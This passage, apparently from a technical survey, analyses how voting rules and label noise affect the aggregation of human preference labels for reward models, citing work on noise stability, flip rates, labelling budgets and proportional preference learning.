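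Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, reach a similar conclusion for annotators who influence one another. In their model, each response has a true quality, and every conversation between two people produces a noisy estimate of each response's quality. Each person averages the estimates from their own conversations and submits a ranking. If the noise is equally large for every response, Borda count and all pairwise-majority rules recover the true order as the network grows, provided nobody relies too heavily on one conversation. Plurality can fail even under these conditions. If the noise differs between responses, pairwise-majority rules still succeed, but Borda count can fail.

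Pairwise majorities remain correct under this kind of noise because the better of two responses is always more likely to rank higher. Borda count also depends on how much more likely, and a response whose quality is hard to judge beats weaker rivals only narrowly. The clean shares in the table would arise if A were truly the best response but people's impressions of it varied about 14 times as much as their impressions of B and C. Borda count would then choose B however many people voted.

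This tolerance of dependence has limits. Procaccia and colleagues note that if everyone copies one person, any reasonable rule that counts votes equally repeats that person's mistakes. A panel of near-identical AI judges is close to this case.

### When the two sides of a pair err at different rates

Majorities survive different rates on different pairs only if the two camps on each pair, the annotators who prefer one response and those who prefer the other, err equally often. Suppose that the first response's supporters err at rate a and the second's at rate b. If the clean margin for the first response is m, the expected recorded margin is

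(1 − a − b)m − (a − b).

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the first response, so m is 0.2. If its supporters err 30% of the time (a) and the other camp errs 10% of the time (b), the recorded margin is 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08. The first response then loses with 46% of the recorded votes. If both camps erred 20% of the time, it would win with 56%.

A preference for length produces this pattern. If a fifth of the people who prefer the shorter response choose the longer one by mistake, and nobody errs in the other direction, support for the shorter response falls from 60% to 48%. The same thing happens in the Mallows example, where small errors reversed a majority because one camp ranked the two responses next to each other and the other did not. With only two responses, Borda count gives the same result as majority vote, so it doesn't prevent the reversal.

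### The measurement that would decide between the rules

The choice depends on the flip rate for each kind of pair, measured separately for the two camps.

| Flip rates, with independent errors | Pairwise majorities | Borda order |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on all pairs and in both camps | Survive | Survives |
| Different between pairs, equal in both camps | Survive | Can change |
| Different between camps | Can reverse | Can change |

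In the first case, developers can choose between Borda count and pairwise majorities on other grounds. The second case favours pairwise majorities. In the third, correcting the labels or removing the cause of the errors is better than changing the voting rule.

Asking each annotator twice is not enough to tell these cases apart. For a given pair, two rounds of labels give two figures, the share of people who chose the first response both times and the share who chose the second both times. But there are three unknowns: the share who actually prefer the first response, and the rate at which each camp errs. A third round would make it possible to estimate all three, if errors were independent between rounds and neither camp erred more than half the time.

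Repeating a comparison still won't reveal a consistent misreading of the instructions. In the CleanRM paper, Pan and colleagues note that flip rates that vary between examples generally can't be identified from noisy labels alone, so a developer also needs some labels known to be clean. About 200 such labels per camp would usually be enough to distinguish a flip rate of 20% in one camp from 10% in the other. Several annotators should label the same pairs so that the developer can check whether their errors coincide.

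Even a correct diagnosis of the errors may not show which rule is best. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to recognise which pattern of shared errors a batch of AI judgements contained and use that to choose one of four aggregation methods. The program recognised the pattern 85% of the time when a batch contained only one, but on batches with mixed patterns it did no better overall than using one method throughout. The four methods did not include Borda count, so the experiment doesn't test the choice in the table, but it suggests that developers should also try the candidate rules on their clean labels before adopting one.

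## How many labels does each comparison get, and how close is the vote?

Majority is Stablest assumes that no voter has much influence and that every clean label is a fair coin toss. Preference data usually fits neither assumption. Most comparisons have between one and five labels, so each label has a lot of influence, and annotators agree with each other far more often than they would by chance.

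### Panels of one to five

Most training data has one label per comparison, mainly because of cost. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that in PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets that aim for culturally diverse annotators, the person who wrote the prompt provides the label. The sole annotator can also be a language model, as GPT-4 was for UltraFeedback.

Even datasets with repeated labels have only a few per comparison. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair, and MultiPref, which has four. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for others to reanalyse and found that few datasets keep several people's labels on the same comparison. SHP is a partial exception, because its labels come from the scores of Reddit comments, which can combine many votes. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment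 Gets Stronger* (2026), SHP marks a comment as preferred if it was posted later than its rival and still scored higher. But Reddit users vote on comments one at a time, so no vote is a direct comparison of the two.

With one label, the annotator's influence is 1. With three, each annotator's influence is 1/2, because their vote decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree. With five, it is 3/8. Getting every influence below 0.1 takes about 64 labels per comparison.

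### Why three annotators look less stable than one

In the expansion of majority vote among three annotators, each squared coefficient is ¼. Three of the terms are single votes and one is the product of all three votes, so the stability is

S_ρ = ¾ρ + ¼ρ³.

The table uses this formula, the matching one for five annotators, and the arcsine limit to give the chance that errors change the outcome.

| Flip rate δ | One annotator | Three | Five | Large-panel limit |
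|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 14% |
| 10% | 10% | 13.6% | 15.6% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% | 29.7% | 31.2% | 33% |

Adding annotators seems to make errors more likely to reverse the vote. At δ = 0.25, errors reverse a single annotator's label 25% of the time. With three annotators, they reverse a unanimous vote 16% of the time and a two-to-one vote 34% of the time. If the votes are coin tosses, three-quarters of panels split two to one, which raises the average above 25%.

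Real annotators are unanimous more often, and that can reverse the comparison. At any flip rate, the chances of reversing a unanimous and a split vote are

3δ² − 2δ³ and 2δ − 3δ² + 2δ³.

If annotators make errors independently and at the same rate δ, the probability that errors flip a unanimous vote of three and the probability that they flip a 2–1 vote add up to 2δ. Their average is δ, the error rate of one annotator, so a panel of three is more stable than a single annotator whenever more than half of its votes would be unanimous without errors.

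The InstructGPT contractors probably pass this test. In a panel of three annotators, all three pairs agree if the vote is unanimous and one pair agrees if it is split, so an agreement rate of 73% means that about 60% of panels would be unanimous. Independent errors lower agreement, so the unanimous share would be higher without them.

The theorem isn't useful for panels this small. Biswas and Sarkar (2022), in *On The "Majority is Least Stable" Conjecture*, worked through the weighted votes available to three people. Apart from versions that reverse someone's vote, the only balanced ones are majority and the dictator rule, and here too the dictator rule is more stable than majority.

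A sharper error term doesn't help either. Eldan, Mikulincer and Raghavendra (2022), in *Noise stability on the Boolean hypercube via a renormalized Brownian motion*, replaced the logarithms in the original bound with a power of the largest influence κ:

[C/(1 − √ρ)] × κ^((1 − ρ)/27),

where C is an unspecified constant. At ρ = 0.5 the exponent is 1/54. An influence of ½ raised to that power is 0.99, and even the influence of one voter among 100 million gives 0.84. Bringing the factor down to 0.1 would require influences of 10⁻⁵⁴.

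### One label or one annotator

The theorem's voter casts one vote on one question, whereas an annotator answers many related questions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months for its family of open reward models. That is roughly 80,000 to 120,000 annotations in total, and each person supplied more than 5% of them on average. MultiPref used many more annotators, 227 according to *ResponseRank* (2025), which works out to about 180 labels each.

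Whether these annotators have small influence depends on whether one reverses a single label or all of an annotator's labels. Suppose 21 annotators each label 500 comparisons between a concise answer and a detailed one, and the reward model learns whichever style gets more of the 10,500 labels. If the labels are coin tosses, reversing one of them changes the learned style with probability 0.008. Reversing all 500 labels from one annotator, as could happen if the annotator misread an instruction, changes it with probability 0.14. If each annotator instead picks one style by coin toss and chooses it in all 500 comparisons, that probability is 0.18. If a single model labels the whole dataset, its influence is 1, however many labels it supplies.

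Pooling many comparisons can also hide disagreements about individual ones. In MultiPref, each comparison has two labels from crowdworkers and two from experts. When both labels within each group agreed, Jha found that the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups' labels gave the same ranking of the dataset's six language models. This is partly because there were so few models. Jha estimates that with 20 models, at least one would almost certainly change places. Jha expects reward models to inherit the disagreements on individual comparisons because they train on individual labels, but did not test this.

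### Majority is Least Stable

Weighting annotators by reliability gives some of them more influence than others. In their Majority is Least Stable conjecture of 1999, Itai Benjamini, Gil Kalai and Oded Schramm proposed that no balanced weighted vote is less stable than a simple majority when the number of voters is odd and each vote is a coin toss.

This conjecture and Majority is Stablest can both be true, despite their names. This conjecture compares majority only with other weighted votes, including those that give a few people a lot of influence. When every influence is small, weighted votes all have nearly the same stability.

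As stated, the conjecture is false. Jain (2017), in *A Counterexample to the "Majority is Least Stable" Conjecture*, gives five voters the weights 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The result differs from a simple majority in only one situation, when the two heavier voters agree with each other and the other three all oppose them. Expanding both rules shows that the simple majority's stability exceeds that of the weighted vote by

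ρ(1 − ρ²)(1 − 5ρ²)/64.

This is positive only when ρ is below about 0.45, which means δ is above about 28%. The table compares how likely the outcome is to change under four sets of weights.

| Weights of five annotators | Largest influence | δ = 5% | δ = 25% | δ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.375 | 8.5% | 31.2% | 42.9% |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 8.1% | 31.2% | 43.0% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 | 6.6% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
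| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 5% | 25% | 40% |

Concentrating weight on fewer annotators usually makes the vote somewhat more stable, but it gives those annotators much more influence. With weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the first annotator loses only when all four others disagree with them.

*When Majority Fails* (Kamath, Kumar and Manurangsi, April 2026) shows almost exactly when the conjecture holds. For every odd number of annotators n ≥ 5, the conjecture is false when the flip rate is between 4/((n − 3)² + 6) and one-half, and true when it is below 4/((n + 7)(n − 1)). For large n, both limits are close to 4/n². With 25 annotators, the conjecture is false above 0.82% and true below 0.52%, so it is false at realistic error rates.

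The counterexample matters little because it changes the winner on only two of the 2ⁿ possible profiles. Kamath and colleagues give an exact formula for the difference in stability, which is less than one in four million for 25 annotators. They favour a weaker version of the conjecture, in which every balanced weighted vote has a stability of at least (2/π) arcsin ρ, the limit that majority approaches as the panel grows.

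Nobody has proved the weaker version, but a bound by Yuval Peres comes fairly close when errors are rare. As *Open Problems in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) states it, the outcome of any weighted vote changes with probability at most about √(2/π) × √δ, or 0.80√δ. For a simple majority in a large panel, the probability is 0.64√δ. At δ = 1%, these values are 8% and 6.4%. Unequal weights therefore reduce stability only slightly in a large panel, even if a few people have most of the weight.

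### When the vote is not close

All the figures so far average over coin-toss votes. If 100 clean labels instead divide 70 to 30 and a quarter of labels flip, the first response should get about 60 recorded votes, give or take 4 or 5. It loses its majority only about 1% of the time, compared with an average of 33% for coin-toss votes.

| Clean vote among 100 annotators | Outcome changes at δ = 5% | At δ = 25% |
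|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 20% | 41% |
| 55 to 45 | 2% | 28% |
| 60 to 40 | Under 0.1% | 12% |
| 70 to 30 | Under 0.1% | 1% |

(These figures come from a normal approximation and count a tie as half a change.)

The number of labels matters as well as the proportions. A vote of 7 to 3 has the same proportions as 70 to 30 but is less stable, and at δ = 25% its outcome changes 24% of the time. A few errors can change the outcome of almost any vote in a small panel that isn't unanimous, whereas in a large panel only near-ties are at much risk.

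### How common are near-ties?

Several datasets report how their annotators divided, usually with "tie" as one of the possible labels.

In MultiPref, Jha found that the two experts on a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. Both pairs of annotators agreed internally on 27.6% of comparisons, but the pairs sometimes contradicted each other, so all four people gave the same label on only about 21%. If they had chosen randomly among three labels, that figure would be 4%. *ResponseRank* reports that 26% of all annotations were ties, after leaving out very long responses.

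For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of samples, two agreed on 53%, and all differed on 8%. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had five people compare pairs of images, and at least four agreed on 66% of pairs. No label got more than three votes on the other pairs, about a third of the total.

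Close votes are therefore common, though much less common than they would be if annotators chose at random. But a close vote doesn't always mean that the responses are equally good. *Diverging Preferences* looks for comparisons where annotators chose different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. A two-to-two split of this kind reflects a real conflict between annotators, which the count alone doesn't show.

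It is also unclear whether votes become less close as the responses grow further apart in quality. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as slides, annotators agreed with an automated judge about half the time when the judge scored two submissions within two points of each other, and 87% of the time when the scores were more than ten points apart. But Jha found that experts and crowdworkers disagreed about equally often when the two models that wrote the responses were similar in quality and when they were very different. The *ReFigBench* result is probably more informative, because the gap between two models is a poor guide to the gap between two particular responses.

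None of these figures gives the share of comparisons on which a large panel would divide almost evenly, because small panels are too noisy to show it. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of a preference share estimated from m independent labels as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true share. With p = 0.7 and four labels, the standard error is 0.23, and the panel splits two to two 26% of the time. When the true split is even, estimating it to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 100 labels.

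The same agreement rate can also come from very different vote splits. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT contractors could arise if every comparison divided people 84 to 16, or if everyone agreed on 46% of comparisons and the other 54% were perfect ties. The choice of voting rule would hardly matter for a large panel in the first case, but it would matter for more than half the data in the second. Developers could find out how close the votes are by collecting 100 labels for each comparison in a random sample.

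### Spending a fixed labelling budget

A developer with money for 30,000 labels could buy one on each of 30,000 comparisons or three on each of 10,000. For learning general tendencies, statistical theory favours spreading them out. Let the developer estimate how often people prefer concise answers, using N labels with m labels on each comparison. The variance of the estimate is

(w + mv)/N,

where w is the average variance among labels on the same comparison and v is the variance of the true share from one comparison to the next. Since m multiplies v, one label per comparison is always best. If annotators agree 73% of the time and are equally likely to prefer either style overall, w is 0.135 and v is 0.115. Three labels per comparison then give almost twice the variance of one. This assumes that a new comparison costs no more than another label on an old one, which is roughly true when a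 language model writes the responses.

Related experiments give mixed evidence about which comparisons are worth paying to label. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) finds that a limited labelling budget is better spent on pairs whose predicted rewards are close, and in the earlier rounds of training. Its labels came from a simulated annotator, and it assumed every pair costs the same to label. Real annotators seem to make more mistakes on close pairs, which would reduce the benefit of choosing them.

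*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) instead suggests comparing more varied responses, including answers to different prompts. In its model, the accuracy of a label depends on the annotator's ability multiplied by the gap in quality between the responses. When the product of squared ability and the variance of response quality rises from 2 to 4, average accuracy rises from 73% to 78%. Annotators are more likely to label a distant pair correctly, but a correct label on a close pair carries more information. The best choice therefore depends on how quickly annotators become unreliable as responses get closer.

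When the Skywork team added 12 million uncurated pairs to an earlier version of their training data, performance barely improved, but it rose steadily when they added curated pairs. Each human annotation cost $0.10 to $0.70, so a second label on 100,000 pairs would cost $10,000 to $70,000. Curation also involved more than collecting second labels, though, and neither this experiment nor the two papers above directly tests relabelling existing pairs against labelling new ones.

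The case for repeated labels is stronger for test data, where a wrong label counts directly against a model that gave the right answer. Many benchmarks already use majority votes, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists MT-Bench, HREF and HelpSteer3 among them, although others still rely on one person. *ResponseRank* trained on one randomly chosen label per MultiPref comparison, to imitate ordinary practice, and tested on the majority's choice. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that, with the number of comparisons held fixed, using more responses per prompt made test accuracy a better guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several responses, though the benefit soon levelled off. The extra responses made no significant difference for predicting the results of reinforcement learning.

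When the vote is close, part of a large panel is a weak substitute for the whole. Kamath and colleagues study missing votes as well as changed ones. For a large panel of coin-toss voters, their formula implies that the majority of a random quarter of the votes differs from the majority of the whole panel a third of the time, and the majority of a random half differs a quarter of the time.

Developers who want a majority of three can get it for less by asking for the third label only when the first two disagree. The winner is always the same as if all three people had voted. If two labelers agree 73% of the time, this takes an average of 2.27 labels per comparison instead of 3, which saves about a quarter of the cost.

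## Is the aim to keep the vote, find the truth or record disagreement?

Whether a third label is worth buying depends on what the developer wants from the vote. The developer may want the outcome that the annotators' clean labels would have given, the response that is actually better, or a record of how people differ. A rule that serves one of these aims well can serve another badly.

### Keeping the vote

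On the first view, the annotators have the right to decide, and the rule should preserve their decision despite random errors. The food-donation service in the study by Kahng and colleagues is a good example. There may be no correct recipient for a delivery of bread, but donors, recipients, volunteers and employees all have a stake in who gets it. These stakeholders also decided how much weight each group should have. If a prediction error changes the recipient, it overrides their decision, even if the new choice is good.

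Noise stability measures how reliably a rule gives the same result when noise changes some of the votes, but it can't be the only test. A dictator is more stable than a majority vote, and a rule that always elects the majority's loser is exactly as stable as one that elects the winner. Those who aim to keep the vote therefore use stability to choose among rules they already consider fair, as Heilman does by first excluding rules that elect Condorcet losers.

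A developer can also lose individual voters' preferences before applying any voting rule. Kahng and colleagues contrast their system with an earlier one for dilemmas facing self-driving cars, which merged models of 1.3 million voters into a single model of society's preferences. Nearly all reasonable voting rules agree on the merged model's choices, but merging may have made the system much less accurate. A reward model also summarizes many people's preferences in a single model.

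### Finding the truth

A developer who wants a reward model to prefer correct answers treats annotators' votes as evidence of which answer is correct, rather than as a record of which answer most of them like. *Voting rules as statistical estimators* (Pivato, 2011) states the classic result, Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters choose between two answers independently, and each is right with the same probability above one-half, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

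Suppose each annotator is independently right 75% of the time. Three annotators are all right with probability 0.75³, or 0.42, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, also 0.42. The majority is therefore right 84% of the time. With five annotators the figure is 90%, and with 25 it is over 99%. Even a panel of 10,001 people who are each right only 51% of the time would have a correct majority about 98% of the time.

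At the same error rate of 25%, however, noise stability falls as the panel grows from one to five annotators. The two results are compatible because they apply the same calculation to different clean votes. If one answer is correct and annotators differ only by mistake, their clean labels are unanimous, so the jury theorem measures how often errors overturn a unanimous vote. Noise stability is an average over votes in which each clean label is a coin toss, and most of those votes are split.

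| Clean vote of five annotators | Share of coin-toss votes | Chance that errors reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 6% | 10% |
| 4 to 1 | 31% | 21% |
| 3 to 2 | 63% | 38% |

The 10% in the first row is the jury's error rate. The average over all three rows is 31%, the figure for noise stability. As the panel grows, errors overturn a unanimous vote less often, but unanimous coin-toss votes also become rarer.

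The jury theorem works in reverse when most annotators make the same mistake. If each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing a longer but incorrect answer, a majority of 25 is wrong about 85% of the time, so a single annotator would be right more often.

With three or more responses, the best rule for finding the truth depends on how annotators err. Pivato reports the economist Peyton Young's results that Kemeny's rule gives the ranking most likely to be true and Borda count gives the response most likely to be best. The Borda result assumes that an annotator recognises, with probability p, that the best response beats any given rival, but orders the remaining responses by coin toss. The chance of finding the best response in a given place is then multiplied by (1 − p)/p with each step down the ballot. With three responses and p = 2/3, the chance is 57% for first place, 29% for second and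 14% for third.

Each Borda point therefore doubles the odds that a response is the best. In the profile of 19 annotators, C had 21 points, B had 20 and A had 16. If all three were equally likely to be best before the ballots were counted, the probabilities afterwards are 65% for C, 33% for B and 2% for A. Mallows noise with φ = 0.5 has the same p for neighbours, but it assumes that annotators also know something about the order of the other responses. Under that model, the same ballots give B a 57% chance of being best and C a 42% chance.

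Pivato proves more generally that a rule gives the most probable answer under some model of independent errors, with some starting probabilities, exactly when it adds up points from each ballot for every possible outcome. Kemeny's rule qualifies because the possible outcomes can be whole rankings. Since so many rules qualify, showing that a rule is the best guess under some error model is only a weak reason to use it. The developer also needs evidence that annotators err in that way.

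### One true ranking or many

Caragiannis and colleagues found that pairwise-majority rules recover the true ranking efficiently under Mallows noise, but Kahng and colleagues proved that the same noise can overturn the outcomes of these rules and that Borda count is robust to it. Caragiannis and colleagues assume that all annotators share one true ranking before noise is added, whereas Kahng and colleagues assume that each annotator has their own.

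This matters because Mallows noise rarely reverses two responses that are far apart on a ballot. If one response is d places above another in an annotator's true ranking, Kahng and colleagues' formula for the chance that the recorded ballot keeps that order is

(d + 1)/(1 − φ^(d+1)) − d/(1 − φ^d).

Under the Mallows model with φ = 0.5, a noisy ranking puts two responses in the correct order 67% of the time if they are neighbours in the true ranking, 76% if they are two places apart and 89% if they are four places apart. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) notes that this probability always rises with distance and is never below one-half.

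When everyone shares one true ranking, any two responses are the same distance apart for every annotator. Each annotator is then more likely than not to order them correctly, as the jury theorem requires, so a large enough majority will be right.

Annotators whose true rankings differ can also place the same two options at different distances from each other. In the earlier profile, 52% of annotators ranked x, y, z and 48% ranked y, z, x, so the majority had x next to y, while the minority had z between them. The noise therefore hid the majority's preference more often than the minority's, and x lost its majority over y. Borda count puts y first with or without the noise.

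Borda count therefore works in both settings, given enough annotators and a large enough gap in scores, while pairwise majorities are reliable only when the truth is shared. With a shared truth, the two methods agree even when the noise does not follow the Mallows model. Caragiannis and colleagues show that, for three common measures of distance between rankings, pairwise-majority rules recover the truth from enough votes whenever rankings further from it are less likely. They prove the same for a family of rules based on positions in the ballots, which includes Borda count. When the truth is shared, the choice between the two families therefore depends on how many labels each needs.

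When annotators have separate preferences, a developer may care more about their total benefit than about preserving the result of a vote. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) compares the total utility of the best response with that of the winner, when ballots are noisy reports of each voter's own utilities. For both Borda count and Copeland's rule, it proves that the ratio is at most

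β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

where β is larger when ballots follow utilities more closely. At β = 5 this is about 5.1. Earlier work found cases where Borda count does nearly this badly for large β, so the bound is close to the best possible. On this measure, Borda count has no better guarantee than Copeland's rule, even though each voter has separate preferences.

### Recording disagreement

The InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time. If they differed only through independent errors, each was right about 84% of the time, and a majority of three would be right 93% of the time. But if they differed only in taste, every label was accurate, and a majority of three would discard about one in seven of them. Those who want to record disagreement object to treating a minority's label as a corrupted copy of the majority's.

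Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that a prompt can have several valid answers. A model asked when Malaysia became independent might answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. If training rewards only the more popular answer, the other disappears, although it may matter more to people in Sabah and Sarawak.

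The researchers looked for such cases by taking recurring topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts and using a language model to turn them into prompts about questions of value. Three language models answered every prompt. The final data covered 107 prompts and 20 participants from Malay, Chinese, Indian and several indigenous communities. Three randomly assigned participants judged the responses to each prompt, marking each response acceptable or not and giving a reason. They could accept any number of the three responses, including none.

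On 85 prompts (79%), two or more responses had majority support, meaning that at least two of the three participants accepted each one. Only 21 prompts had a single response with majority support, and one had none. On 23 prompts, two or more responses had unanimous support. The response in position C had majority support on 73 prompts but had the most acceptances, after tie-breaking, on only 14.

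The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support, and about 18% would have had two or more with unanimous support, close to the 21% observed. Chua and colleagues also found no correlation between how many responses participants accepted and how popular those responses were, but random acceptance would give the same result.

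The written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted some pragmatic advice. Two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations, and valued its realistic options. The researchers present such cases as illustrations and do not estimate how common they are.

A defender of ordinary training could add that a person can accept two responses and still prefer one. A reward model also scores every response, so two that are almost equally popular can have similar scores. The less popular one disappears mainly in the final training step. In the idealised version of that step, an optimiser of strength β multiplies the language model's initial odds between two responses by the odds of the vote raised to the power β. Suppose the model is initially equally likely to give either response, and annotators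 prefer the first by 60% to 40%. After training, it gives the first response 60% of the time at β = 1, which matches the vote, and 98% of the time at β = 10.

### Rules that do not pick one winner

Some researchers want the final model to give each answer in proportion to its share of the vote. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that if 50.1% of annotators prefer one response, an optimiser of unlimited strength will always produce it. A tiny shift in the vote would make the model always produce the other response.

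The simplest proportional rule is random dictatorship, which draws an annotator at random for each reply and follows their first choice. Each response then appears in proportion to its share of first choices. Unlike an ordinary dictator rule, this gives every annotator the same power. But like plurality, it requires first choices, which a developer can't recover from pairwise comparisons alone.

Kim and colleagues instead use an upper limit on each response's share of first places. Anyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to every rival, so this share can't exceed the response's vote share in its weakest head-to-head contest. Their rule makes each response's probability proportional to this limit. In the profile of 19 annotators, it gives the following results.

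| Response | Share of first places | Share in weakest contest | Probability under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37% | 37% | 27% |
| B | 32% | 53% | 38% |
| C | 32% | 47% | 35% |

The limits add up to 26/19, so every response is guaranteed at least 19/26 (73%) of its share of first places. A, the most popular first choice, gets exactly that minimum. The result is only roughly proportional, but a developer can calculate the guarantee from the comparisons alone.

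Proportional rules conflict with pairwise-majority rules, because a rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner gives no probability to any other option, even one that some people rank first. Kim and colleagues add a setting that moves gradually between the two. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The film chosen by ordinary reward-model training was preferred to a random film 78% of the time, but some people's favourites had no chance of being chosen. With the new method at its most proportional, the chosen film was preferred to a random one 60% of the time, and every favourite had on average at least 49% of its proportional share. On a small language model, with another model simulating the annotators, the method was slightly more proportional than direct preference optimisation in two of three tests and less proportional in the third.

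Maximal lotteries also return probabilities, but for a different purpose. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) defines one as a set of probabilities that no other set beats. If someone draws one response from the maximal lottery and another from any other lottery, on average at least as many annotators will prefer the first as prefer the second. When three responses form a cycle, the probability of each is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so equal margins give each response one-third. Suppose A beats B by 60% to 40%, B beats C by 70% to 30%, and C beats A by 55% to 45%. The margins are 20, 40 and 10 points, so A gets 40/70, or 57%, B gets 14% and C gets 29%.

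A maximal lottery gives all the probability to a Condorcet winner if there is one, even if it won every contest by one vote. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they want training to respect majorities. Maximal lotteries therefore belong with the pairwise-majority rules and record disagreement only when there is a tie or a cycle. They don't require a reward model. Nash learning from human feedback approximates them by training a language model to produce responses people prefer to those of any competing model.

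A larger reward model does not replace these methods. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) considers a cycle in which each response beats the next by two to one, which no set of rewards can reproduce. A model with coarse features may treat two of the responses as identical, which hides the cycle but forces the model to predict a tie between them. Finer features fix that error but expose the cycle. In experiments on synthetic data and three preference datasets, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

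### Telling mistakes from disagreement

A proportional rule also gives mistakes a share of the output. If 10% of labels flip at random, a 60% preference only drops to 58%, but a response that nobody prefers gets 10% of the labels. In the earlier example of a request to reschedule for 10 AM, random dictatorship would give the wrong time in one reply out of ten, while a majority of five would do so less than 1% of the time.

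*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends deciding task by task whether to keep disagreement between annotators. It treats disagreement as noise if it comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or administrative errors, and advises developers to correct the mistakes or improve the instructions. When a task requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experiences, the paper considers their disagreement information worth keeping.

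Within a task, the most direct test for carelessness is to ask the same annotator the same question again. Checking labels against an expert's makes an annotator with unusual tastes look careless. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows that repeated labels can also give a more precise estimate of an annotator's quality, if careful annotators give the same answers consistently enough.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged answers to their own questions, so only they could supply the right labels. The retest implied a flip rate of about 15% for "much better" labels, so even a perfect model of the participants' preferences would predict only about 85% of them. The researchers' model predicted 73%. They trained and tested it only on "much better" labels because these were more consistent. This left 291 of the 673 labels that favoured one response, which removed many errors but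 also people's milder preferences.

Asking annotators for their reasons gives another way to check labels. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained each label. Two months later they judged all the explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. A label counts as an error only if everyone who gave it later rejects their own explanation for it. Anonymity is important here because people often defend a choice they believe they made.

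Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed the same data under two definitions of error. When they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, error rates varied more between questions than between annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on a log-odds scale. When they counted only labels that annotators later rejected themselves, error rates varied far more between annotators (1.19) than between questions (0.05), although the annotator figure is imprecise because there were only four annotators. The main problem seems to be difficult questions under the first definition and unreliable annotators under the second.

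Chew and colleagues also propose testing whether annotators share one truth by looking at who accepts whose explanations. If acceptance depends mainly on the question, annotators are probably all trying to give the same correct answer, and a developer can reasonably combine their labels. If certain pairs of annotators consistently accept each other's reasoning and reject that of others, the annotators probably interpret the task in different ways, and the developer should model their preferences separately or keep the full distribution of labels.
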